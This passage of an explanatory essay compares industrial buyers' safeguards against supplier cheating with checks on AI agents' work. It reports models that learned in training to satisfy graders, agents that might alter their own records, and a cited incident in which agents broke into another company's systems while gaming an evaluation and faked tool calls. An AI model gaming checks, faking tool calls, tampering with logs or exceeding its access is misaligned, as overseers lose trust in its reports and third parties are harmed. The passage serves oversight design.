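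Industrial buyers also protect themselves by choosing the sample, using laboratories that the supplier does not control, and penalising cheating. Approval can also depend on what happens later. deVadoss gives two American examples. A standard airworthiness certificate remains effective only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules, and the drug regulator can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval if later studies fail to confirm its benefit.

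Buyers of agents' work can borrow these defences, as the reply says, but some will be weaker. A factory that submits a part ten times has to make ten parts, whereas an agent's tenth attempt may cost very little. A fine gives a company's managers a reason to stop cheating, but it does not change a model that learned in training to satisfy graders. The company would have to retrain or replace the model, and the company may not know anything is wrong, because nobody decided to cheat.

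Agents are easier to inspect than factories in that the software around an agent can record every command it gives and every answer it receives, and a team can run the same agent again under different conditions. But the record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's findings on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.
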